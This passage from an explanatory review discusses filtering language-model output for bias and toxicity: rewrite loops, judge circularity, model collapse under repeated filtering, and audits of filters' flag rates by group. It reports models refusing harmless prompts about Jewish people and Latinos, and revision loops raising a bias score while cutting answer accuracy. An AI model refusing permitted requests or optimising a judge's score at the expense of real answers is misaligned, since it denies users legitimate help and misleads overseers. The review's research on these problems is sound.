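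The main test used 800 prompts about age, gender, race and religion. The model had to continue a text for some prompts and reply in a conversation for others. GPT-4 scored the outputs for bias, and the table shows its average scores across the four topics.

| Generator | Continuations | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 → 10.5 | 17.1 → 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 → 16.8 | 16.0 → 11.0 |
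| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0 → 15.9 | 19.5 → 13.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 → 8.9 | 13.4 → 9.5 |

Bias scores fell for all four generators on every topic. But even before filtering, every average in the table was between 0 and 39, the range that GPT-4's instructions reserve for neutral text without prejudice. A few individual responses may still have been badly biased, and the averages don't show whether the filter removed some of those or mostly made acceptable text more cautious.

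Results varied more on 900 multi-turn dialogues, where a judge decided whether the model's answer agreed with a biased opinion. Mistral's share of biased answers fell from 83.6 to 16.4 percent in one type of dialogue, but only from 98.8 to 85.5 percent when the dialogue required answers in a fixed format. Llama 2's share in the fixed-format dialogues stayed at 88.5 percent. The filter can only choose among responses that the generator writes, so it can do little when nearly all of them agree with the biased opinion.

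Standard measures of quality showed almost no damage. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity for six generators on three sets of prompts, and it rose in only one of the 18 cases, from 6.03 to 8.50 for Mistral's continuations. The share of distinct word pairs never fell by more than 0.01. But predictable text scores well on perplexity, and neither measure tests whether a response meets the user's request.

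The paper's examples suggest that filtering sometimes made the continuation inconsistent with the user's text. One user text begins "I don't like eighteen-year-old parents" and calls them immature. The unfiltered model continued the attack, while the filtered version answered that "maturity does not necessarily correlate with age" and defended young parents. That would be a reasonable reply from a chatbot, but the task was to continue the user's text, so the writer seems to change their mind halfway through.

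Another user asked for three possible reasons why women are often associated with sewing. The unfiltered model's answer was that women had been less capable in technical fields. The filtered model's answer was that biology should not dictate social roles, and it included no reasons. An answer about which jobs were historically open to women would have been fair and useful, but a loop that selects only for fairness would not favor it over the filtered one.

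### Rewriting only the harmful words

AEGIS, from Park and colleagues, tells the generator which words to change, in the hope that it will leave the rest alone. The system works on English, Chinese and Korean:

1. A detector marks the harmful stretches of a sentence, labels each as mild or severe, and identifies the group under attack. It ignores stretches of a single token and those it is less than 60 percent confident about.
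2. A small Llama or Qwen model rewrites the sentence with these labels in its prompt.
3. The program scores the rewrite for toxicity and compares it with the original using BERTScore, which matches words by the numerical representations that a language model gives them. Synonyms therefore count as similar.
4. If either score misses its threshold, the generator considers whether all the toxicity is gone and the meaning intact, then rewrites again. The loop allows up to three rounds.

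The team also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much of the meaning survived and how much of the toxicity was gone, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Toxicity | BERTScore | Meaning kept | Toxicity removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewrite without marked words | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Rewrite with marked words | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Marked words and further rounds | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

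Marking the words made the largest difference. Further rounds lowered toxicity from 0.35 to 0.25, but the evidence on whether they preserved meaning is mixed, since BERTScore fell by 0.02 while Gemini's rating rose by 0.19. A rating of 3 means "some of the meaning is preserved", so even the best version lost a good deal of meaning.

The two measures of toxicity also contradict each other. Without marked words, the rewrites had a toxicity score of 0.84, which suggests they were still highly toxic, but Gemini rated most of the offensive language as removed. In Korean, the generator with the lowest toxicity score (0.34) got Gemini's worst rating for removing toxicity (2.09), and the one with the highest score (0.59) got the best rating (4.63).

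High similarity doesn't necessarily mean a rewrite succeeded either. ParaDetox, an older rewriting system the team tested for comparison, got a perfect 5.00 from Gemini for keeping the meaning but only 1.53 for removing toxicity. It apparently kept the meaning by leaving most of the offensive language in place.

### When the claim itself is harmful

Rewriting works best when the hostility is in the wording. AEGIS turned "You are a f\*\*king idiot!" into "You're being really thoughtless!", which still criticizes the same person. In a Korean example, it deleted "Those leftist bastards!" and kept the sentence before it, about people who don't know what they did wrong. The result is polite, but it no longer identifies the people the writer was attacking.

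When the claim itself is demeaning, the loop cannot both preserve the meaning and remove the harm. A faithful rewrite of the Chinese sentence about disabled people would still call them a burden to society, so making it harmless requires dropping or changing that claim, as AEGIS did. The loop can then meet both of its thresholds only if the similarity score fails to reflect the change.

More rounds of revision can't help when a text has no faithful non-toxic rewrite. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which used GPT-4o mini to build a detoxification dataset, reports that the model still refused to rewrite some texts. It adds that the people who built an earlier dataset by hand also found texts they could not make non-toxic without changing the meaning. A loop that edits people's comments therefore needs a way to report that no faithful rewrite exists, so a person can decide what to do.

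Park and colleagues don't report how often AEGIS changes a claim. Human ratings from *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts rewritten by GPT and Gemini models, give a rough idea. Raters found the meaning preserved in 86 to 93 percent of rewrites, depending on the set. The smaller models in AEGIS could well change the meaning more often.

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) also checks tone with a model that labels each rewrite toxic, neutral or polite. This can catch an angry complaint that has turned into a compliment. It would probably not catch the sentence about disabled people, because that sentence has the neutral tone a detoxification loop is supposed to produce.

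### What further rounds add

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) had GPT-3.5 complete especially difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts, then asked it seven times to assess its sentence and write a less toxic one. Krishna measured the results with Perspective but gave the model no classifier scores. In the first round, average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.18 at a low temperature and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a higher one, with little further improvement in later rounds.

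After the first step, about 70 percent of texts were less toxic than before and about 10 percent were more toxic. The share that worsened grew in later steps but always stayed below the share that improved. A loop that stops once a text passes, or keeps the best-scoring version, would avoid many of these increases in toxicity.

One text scored above 0.8 at first and still scored above 0.7 after seven corrections. The instructions required the model to repeat the opening, which contained an insult, so no continuation could have lowered the score much.

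Krishna's example of a success is also doubtful. Its score reportedly fell from above 0.8 to 0.1 in one step, but the model's reply contains two versions of the sentence, and the one labelled as the final completion still opens with the original obscenity. A score of 0.1 fits only the other version, so Krishna may have scored a sentence that the loop would not have released.

In *STARDTOX*, Tahmasebi, Nikzad and colleagues used Perspective both to guide the revisions and to score the results. On 100 moderately toxic openings, GPT-3.5's average toxicity fell from 12.1 to 5.5 percent after one revision and 5.1 after two. Asking for fair text in the original prompt reduced it to 7.4 percent, which means much of the benefit didn't require a loop.

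The bias results show how an extra round can improve a score while making the answers worse. The test, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The table gives the results for its ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer and the correct choice is "unknown".

| | Bias score | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| No revision | 58.1 | 32.7% |
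| One revision | 21.0 | 28.2% |
| Two revisions | 16.1 | 17.6% |

After two revisions, the model gave an unsupported answer to 82 percent of the ambiguous questions, which is worse than choosing at random among the three options. The bias score still fell, because fewer of the unsupported guesses favoured the stereotype. On questions whose answer was in the text, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent, although the paper's abstract says the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

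In other tests, scores settled instead of getting worse. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated a general instruction to avoid harmful content for up to ten rounds. Toxicity levelled off within about six rounds on average. On BBQ, performance was best after the first round and then stayed the same. The language-only experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, so other models may take more or fewer rounds to settle. A score can also settle without being low, as Krishna's stubborn example shows.

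The output also became less varied. Liu and colleagues measured semantic uncertainty, which is higher when repeated responses to the same prompt differ more in meaning. It kept falling until about round ten, after toxicity had already levelled off. The last few rounds therefore seem to have made the output more uniform without making it less toxic.

This loss of variety doesn't show up in simpler measures. When Mousavi and colleagues ran up to four rounds of revision with a group of critic models, average toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068 and the share of distinct word sequences rose slightly, but texts can make the same point in different words. Repeated revision doesn't always reduce variety. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that diversity scores for mathematics answers were still between 0.80 and 0.97 at the fourth round, depending on the model. An instruction to be harmless may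 push every text toward the same safe message, whereas the aim of a maths critique is a correct solution.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise toxicity and used it to measure how closely the generator's internal state matched toxic or non-toxic text. The corrective instructions moved the state away from toxicity. When the team inserted an instruction to be immoral in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the state immediately moved back towards it, even after several rounds of corrective instructions.

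The changes inside the model are also small. In an earlier study, *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared the internal state of a different 7-billion-parameter model with and without the corrections. On a scale from 0 to 2, the measure of toxicity was 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best. They conclude that self-correction is superficial because the model finds a shortcut to more acceptable wording but does not remove the underlying associations. An operator should therefore expect to run the loop on every new output, because revising one text doesn't improve the next draft.

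### Judges that score what they taught

In many of these experiments, the model used to evaluate the results also helped to produce them. GPT-4 labelled the training data for BiasFilter and then scored its output, using the same scoring instructions both times. The reward model was trained to give higher scores to text that GPT-4 rates as fair, so a fall in GPT-4's bias scores mainly confirms that the training worked and is weaker evidence that people would find the text less biased.

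Cheng and colleagues also included a more independent check, a separate classifier called Regard that scores how favourably a text portrays a social group. Its score rose in 30 of the 32 combinations of generator, task and topic, for example from 0.35 to 0.44 for Mistral's continuations about gender. The filter therefore changed the text in a way that another model could detect, but a more favourable portrayal of a group isn't necessarily a fairer one.

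Circular scoring also matters less when competing methods have the same advantage. ARGS, which also uses a reward model to steer generation, was trained on the same GPT-4 labels. It reduced Llama 3's average bias score on continuations to 14.4, while BiasFilter reduced it to 10.5, a difference that the shared labels can't easily explain.

Replacing the judge with a related model would not make the evaluation independent. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from or one derived from it, or from another model in the same family. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that a model's bias toward its own output grows when it repeatedly criticises and revises its own text and decides whether each revision is better.

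GPT-4o-mini was both a generator and the only judge in Ur Raheem's experiments, but it showed no obvious favouritism, since its own unfiltered English words had the lowest average fairness score of the four generators. A larger problem is that in critique-and-revise, the judge gives the generator advice on what to change and then scores the revision. The generator can raise its score by following that advice, whether or not it is good, so the loop may over-optimise the score. This could explain part of critique-and-revise's large lead over self-audit, where the generator has to find the problem itself.

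In AEGIS, the detector that guides the rewriting also contributes to the final toxicity score. Gemini is a more independent judge because its developer made neither the detector nor the generators. However, its ratings disagree with the toxicity score, and there are no human ratings to check either against.

None of the three bias and rewriting experiments had people rate the final output. Neither Ur Raheem nor Park and colleagues used human raters, and the people in the BiasFilter study checked only training pairs. The strongest generator tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models may stay coherent when a filter checks every word, as GPT-4o-mini mostly did, but a better generator doesn't make the judge more reliable. A more convincing test would have people compare a few hundred drafts with their revisions, without knowing which is which, and rate how biased each version is and whether the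 two have the same meaning.

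## Training on filtered output over several rounds

In a longer loop, a model writes a batch of text, a filter drops part of it, and a developer trains the next model on what remains. That model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The filter's errors can accumulate because each model learns from the mix of text that the previous round of filtering left.

The main experiments that run this loop for several rounds filter for properties other than toxicity and bias, such as the topic of a news text or the class of an image. Any conclusion drawn from them about toxicity and bias filters is therefore an inference. Studies of toxic text in training data train each model only once.

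### Model collapse without a filter

Model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, can happen without any content filter. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small GPT-style model on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". They then had the model generate 10,000 new expressions, trained a fresh model on a dataset that included some or all of them, and repeated the cycle for 50 generations.

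The team chose logic expressions because a computer can check each one exactly. To measure diversity, they counted the token changes needed to turn one expression into another, divided by the length of the longer one, and averaged the result over all pairs.

| Training data for each new model | Diversity lost after 50 generations |
|---|---:|
| Only the previous model's output | 100% (by generation 39) |
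| 90% from the previous dataset, 10% new output | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and each generation's output | 30% |
| A growing dataset; additions are 10% fresh real data | 22% |
| A growing dataset; additions are 25% fresh real data | 11% |

In the first row, the model ended up repeating a single expression. With a growing dataset and no fresh data, the loss was about 36 percent, so fresh real data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model had only 10.6 million parameters, and most settings were run once.

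Two simpler measures would not have revealed the loss of diversity. The share of true expressions fell by about 20 percent in the first generation, but with purely synthetic data it rose to 100 percent by generation 6. The number of distinct expressions stayed stable for about ten generations, while diversity was already falling steeply.

Collapse happens partly because each model learns from a limited sample. If a rare expression is missing from that sample by chance, the model has no example of it to learn from. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a random walk, in which every round of training adds a small error to the model's parameters and nothing corrects these errors. The sampling temperature of 0.8 probably sped up the collapse in Briesch and colleagues' experiment. A temperature below 1 makes likely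 tokens even likelier, so every generation involved mild selection for likely text even without a filter.

### How selection adds up

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when someone selects which outputs the next model trains on. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four versions of a picture. Users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset.

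In the theory, the generator produces K candidates, and candidate x wins with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. The next model learns the distribution of the winners. Writing s(x) for e^r(x), the update rule for large K is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × s(x) / (average of s over the old model's output)

The same rule applies to a filter that accepts each text x with probability s(x). Welbl and colleagues used this formula for a single round of filtering. Over t rounds, the loop multiplies the original probability of x by s(x)^t and rescales the results to sum to 1.

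The rule also shows why the average score rises. Averaging s over the new model's output gives

new average = old average + (variance of s / old average)

The average score therefore rises as long as some texts score better than others. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any K of at least 2. In the long run, the model produces only texts with the highest score, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

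A filter with a fixed threshold treats all passing texts alike, so the mix of generated texts keeps shifting over repeated rounds only if each new model still produces some of the kinds of text that the filter removed. It probably will, because language models generalise from their training texts.

### A worked example with three topics

Suppose a model writes only harmless texts, of which 50 percent are about cooking, 30 percent about travel and 20 percent about Islam. The filter passes every text about cooking and travel but only 90 percent of those about Islam. Each new model learns the topic shares of the texts that passed but still writes the full range of texts on each topic, so the pass rates stay the same.

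In the first round, 98 of every 100 texts survive the filter, and 18 of these are about Islam, so the topic's share falls from 20 percent to 18/98, or 18.4 percent. The ratio of texts about Islam to all other texts starts at 20/80, or 0.25, and shrinks by a tenth each round. After ten rounds the ratio is 0.25 × 0.9^10, or 0.087, and the topic's share is 0.087/1.087, or 8.0 percent.

| Rounds | Cooking | Travel | Islam | Share of texts the filter passes |
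|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 30.6% | 18.4% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 34.5% | 8.0% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 60.7% | 36.4% | 2.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 99.99% |

Cooking and travel keep their ratio of five to three because the filter treats them alike. An operator would probably watch the last column, which improves as the topic disappears. None of the texts was harmful, so the apparent progress comes entirely from the model no longer writing about Islam.

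### What real data changes

If every training set also contains unfiltered real data, the topic shares settle at a stable mix. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give the formula for large K. If a share η of the training data is filtered output and the rest is real, the long-run probability of x is

p(x) = (1 − η) × p_real(x) × Z / (Z − η × s(x))

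where Z is the average of s over the long-run output. In the example, this gives the following long-run shares for texts about Islam, whose share in the real data is 20 percent.

| Real data in each training set | Long-run share of texts about Islam |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 18.5% |

A small amount of real data is much better than none, but with 10 percent real data the topic still shrinks by almost half. The real data also has to be free of the same bias. If the developer runs the filter on it too, the last figure falls from 18.5 to 16.9 percent.

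Adding unfiltered real data brings back toxic text as well. Suppose 5 percent of real text is toxic, and the filter passes a fifth of toxic texts and all harmless ones. If each round's training data were half unfiltered real text and half filtered output, the toxic share of the model's output would settle at about 2.8 percent. Training on filtered output alone would bring it close to zero. The developer has to accept some toxicity to protect the harmless topics, or use a better classifier on the real data than on the generated text.

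Ferbach and colleagues tested the effect of real data on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. Their filter favoured images that a classifier was confident about, whatever the class, but the class shares became increasingly unequal because the classifier's confidence differs between classes. A toxicity classifier that is less confident about harmless text in some dialects could have a similar effect. When two thirds of the training data was real, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average confidence still rose.

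Wei and colleagues ran a similar loop on text. GPT-2 generated 5,000 news texts per round, a simulated user with a preference for sports selected 2,500 of them, and the model trained on those. By round ten, more than 90 percent of the output was about sports. When the simulated user preferred science and technology, that topic came to dominate the output.

The speed of this takeover is weak evidence of how a slightly biased filter would behave. At the settings used, a text clearly about sports could have a selection weight up to 148 times that of a text on another topic. In the worked example, the favoured topics have a weight only 1.1 times that of the disfavoured one.

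The GPT-2 experiment also shows that real data doesn't guarantee balanced output. The real data was split evenly among four topics and made up 90 percent of each training set, but only 12 percent of the output was world news. GPT-2 did not reproduce the mix it was trained on, even without selection. A developer therefore has to count topics in the model's output as well as in the training data.

A possible remedy is to include extra real examples of whatever needs protection. If the real data is to guarantee a category a certain share of the whole training set, its share of the real data has to be at least

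target share / (1 − η)

If filtered output makes up 67 percent of the training data and the target for a category is 8 percent, that category must make up about 24 percent of the real data. In the image experiment, this kept all four protected classes above 8 percent. With GPT-2, Wei and colleagues raised the target because the model reproduced the mix poorly, and world news reached 14.0 percent, just short of the intended 15. The method protects only the categories someone has listed.

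Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single stable mix, even when users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. But the proof relies on worst-case constants. At their experimental settings, it holds only if no more than about one text in ten billion is filtered output, so it doesn't cover the stability they observed in experiments with 10 percent filtered data.

Filtered text can also affect models outside the loop when other developers train on it. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show mathematically in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that models which train on one another's output become more alike. Text from a second developer's model may then do little to restore the variety that the first model has lost.

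### Selection by people with opposed aims

A filter's verdicts often depend on many people, who may want different things. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the theory to a loop in which a share m of the selectors has a different aim from the rest. If s is the majority's score for a text and s′ is the minority's, their update rule for large K implies that the majority's average score changes each round by

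(1 − m) × variance of s / average of s + m × covariance of s and s′ / average of s′

If the two groups tend to like the same texts, the covariance is positive and the average keeps rising. If they tend to like opposite texts, the second term is negative, and the average may fall or go up and down.

A minority of selectors with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with milder ones. Suppose the model writes two kinds of text equally often. The majority scores the first kind 1 and the second 0.5, while the minority scores them 0.1 and 1. The model's output then starts to shift toward the second kind once the minority makes up more than 29 percent of the selectors.

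Wei and Zhang tested the theory on images. They reversed a fifth of the preference labels, chosen to do the most damage, and the model ended up generating mostly the classes that users wanted least. Adding real data moved the class shares closer to those of the real data, but not towards what users preferred. Real data can therefore limit how far a bad filter moves the model, but it can't replace a good filter.

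A toxicity filter trained on user reports could have the same problem if an organised group reports harmless posts about people it dislikes. Discarding unusual judgements could help, but Wei and Zhang warn that it may also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups, whose members may be the best judges of whether a text about them is harmful.

### When filtering prevents collapse

Filtering can also make synthetic data more useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied models that learn from generated answers to questions, after a verifier has removed some of the answers. For a simple classification task with unlimited data, they prove that the new model learns the correct rule as long as the generator's error rate is below

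1 / (1 + share of wrong answers kept / share of right answers kept)

If a verifier keeps 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data as long as the generator is wrong no more than 83 percent of the time. Above that rate, the new model learns the opposite of the correct rule.

The team also trained a model on 200,000 correct examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

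Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than the generator, which was based on Llama 2, but selecting training data with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting it at random. Training on summaries that the generator selected produced a model better than the generator. A stronger model is therefore not always a better filter, so developers need to measure how often a filter keeps good and bad texts from the generator they use.

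These results are encouraging for tasks with checkable answers, but the 83 percent figure does not apply to toxicity. A classifier can learn the right answer even if a minority of its training labels are wrong, because the majority determines the answer, whereas a text generator learns to reproduce the minority too. If 2 percent of the filtered text is toxic, the next model will probably write toxic text at roughly that rate. Feng and colleagues also trained on each filtered dataset only once, so their experiments don't show what happens when the new model's output goes back through the filter.

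Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested filtering over several rounds, using images, in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*. They observed that the internal representations of generated images became less distinct from one generation to the next. They trained a classifier on the representations of real images and used it to remove the generated images it was least confident about before training the next model. They report that this mitigates collapse better than existing methods.

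Ferbach and colleagues also filtered by a classifier's confidence, and the classes' shares became unequal. The two findings are compatible, because a filter can keep images realistic while making some kinds of image rarer. Preventing a decline in quality therefore doesn't guarantee that every group or topic keeps its share.

Han and colleagues' filter comes closest to protecting the whole distribution. During training, they estimate the distribution's parameters twice, once from the selected data and once from a set of examples labelled as good, and penalise the filter if the two estimates are too far apart. If the filter meets their conditions, the error shrinks towards zero instead of accumulating. They developed the method for simple distributions such as the normal distribution, which have far fewer parameters than a language model.

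The two outcomes differ mainly in what the filter compares each text with. The filters that prevented collapse measured correctness or closeness to real data, so they removed errors that would otherwise have built up. A toxicity score measures neither. A lower score always counts as better, even when a harmless topic has become rarer than it should be. Losing many correct answers also matters little in mathematics, as long as the remaining ones teach the method, but a filter for a general text generator should also preserve the range of subjects and dialects.

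Even an accurate filter can't remove every bias, because a bias can pass from one model to the next through training text that the filter doesn't flag.

### Does removing toxic text before training help?

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on data from which toxic text had been filtered at different thresholds. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Quality filters, by contrast, improved performance even when they removed more than 10 percent of the data. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filter also made their model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by or about some minorities.

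Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic data can help if the developer later steers the model away from toxicity. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on clean web text mixed with 0 to 25 percent text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts overlap. In a toy model, concepts with few training examples overlapped more with others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it may therefore disturb unrelated abilities. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state recognised toxic text slightly better when the training data included 4chan.

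Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting their internal state away from toxicity as they generated text. With steering, toxicity fell at first as this share rose, then increased at higher shares. They report that models trained with some toxic data offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

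The paper tested one small model and one source of toxic text, which is too little to support its claim of a definitive answer on whether developers should filter toxic data. Every version was trained on the same amount of clean text, so the versions with more 4chan text had up to 28 percent more training data in total. The extra data could explain part of the improvement in general knowledge that the team found with moderate amounts of toxic data.

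Whether filtering helps thus depends on what happens after training. A developer who releases the model without further safety measures has good reason to remove toxic text, but one who plans to steer the model or use it to detect toxic text may be better off keeping some. In a loop that filters every round, each new model would be trained on fewer toxic examples, and a model that also screens its own drafts could gradually become worse at screening.

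Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues compare their approach with MEDA and INST, two methods that add toxicity information to the training text so that the model can learn to tell toxic from harmless writing. They report a better balance for their own approach, but labelling has an advantage over several rounds of training. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless text about Islam as toxic, the text stays in the training data, and a later developer can correct the label.

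## Audits of whose language and identity gets flagged

The worked examples so far are based on the assumption that a filter wrongly stops more text about one group than about others. To test whether real filters do this, an auditor collects text from or about several groups, runs it through the same filter and compares the share flagged in each group.

The simplest audits change one word at a time. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open-source toxicity classifier, on two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman, identical except for the man's religion. The score was 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim, so a filter with a threshold of 0.70 would block only the sentence about the Muslim man. But a few invented sentences don't show how often a filter makes this mistake on ordinary text.

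Text that people wrote for their own purposes is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the sets being compared may not be equally harmless. Ghimire also scored 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless but acknowledges that some may not be. If one set contained more insults, even an unbiased classifier would give it a higher average.

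### Adjusting for the mix of texts

If someone has labelled the texts as toxic or harmless, an auditor can correct for such differences. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this when they measured how often 21 language models refused prompts about different groups. The same method works for a separate gate. It calculates the flag rate on each group's toxic and harmless texts separately, then combines the two rates with the same weights for every group:

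adjusted rate = rate on the group's harmless texts × share of all texts that are harmless + rate on the group's toxic texts × share of all texts that are toxic

Suppose a filter flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 10 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. An auditor tests it on equal numbers of texts about two groups, but half of the texts about the first group are toxic, compared with a fifth of those about the second. The filter then flags 45 percent of the first set and 24 percent of the second. The rate is 34.5 percent for both groups after adjusting each set to the overall toxic share of 35 percent, which shows that the filter treats them alike.

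In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, adjusting for the mix of texts changed refusal rates by only up to about 2 percentage points, and large differences between groups remained among harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's two highest refusal rates were for harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people (16.3 percent) and Latinos (11.5 percent). An older Llama model refused to respond to a writer who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

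### Seven filters on sentences from the web

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared filters for training data with guard models for chatbots. They ran all of them on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for language models. Four of the systems were training-data filters:

- **Shutterstock list:** a list of mostly sexual words, which Google used to filter the web corpus C4.
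- **Hatebase list:** a list of mainly racist and misogynist terms.
- **Dolma classifier:** a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data.
- **HateBERT:** a version of BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse.

The other three were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a guard model released with a safety benchmark. The team counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

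The team identified whom each sentence mentioned by searching for words for genders and nationalities and by looking up people's names in Wikidata, an open database that records gender and country of birth. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
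| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary web text, because the team calculated them only on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard flagged only 1.5 to 4.2 percent. Llama Guard's 38 percent rate for sentences about transgender people therefore does not apply to everything written about them.

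The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 percent. The sample may include some sentences that none of the filters flagged, or the filters may have had different settings when the team selected the sentences.

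### Why the rate for Central Americans is so high

The paper does not explain the Central American figures, but the sentences were probably mostly sexual, not hateful or rude. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of them, while the list of slurs flagged 0.2 percent and the Dolma toxicity classifier 8.1 percent. Many may have come from pornography or escort advertisements that mention a woman's nationality. If so, Llama Guard was mostly reacting to sexual content, and its 95.9 percent flag rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a news report from Guatemala.

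The same explanation probably accounts for part of the gap for transgender people and women. The sexual word list and all three guards flagged both groups more often than the comparison group, while the other three filters flagged them at about the same rate or less often. Stranisci and colleagues describe the differences as over-flagging, but they did not compare the groups on sentences with similar content. Adjusting for sexual content, as Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for toxicity, would show how much of the gap remains.

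Some of the gap may well be real over-flagging. The word list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and Llama Guard flagged 38.1 percent, so at least 38.7 percent contained a listed word but passed Llama Guard. Many of those sentences could be about health, relationships or the arts. In one sentence that automated systems flagged but human annotators would have kept, a reviewer calls a young lesbian and a drag queen the most compelling characters in a story.

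### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether each should be removed from training data. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guards flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, and such sentences tend to be borderline, so these figures can't be treated as false positive rates.

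The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than simply judging whether it was harmful. They sometimes recommended keeping text as training data that many operators would not want a chatbot to write. They recommended keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. They also recommended keeping a claim that the Democratic Party was bringing foreigners into the United States for their votes, because they thought a model should learn that people hold this view.

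Even with this broad question, the two students gave the same answer only 85 percent of the time, and much of that agreement would have happened by chance because they kept most sentences. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent how people from different backgrounds judge harm. Still, the result suggests that filters and guards flag a lot of text that a careful reader would keep, especially when those tools disagree with each other.

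### How filtering changes who appears in training data

In an earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured the effect on ordinary web text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets, and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and filters that favour text resembling Wikipedia. Developers of newer models tended to disclose less, and the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filtering. Very few developers had tried to limit the effect on minorities.

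Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata. They sorted the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

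| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
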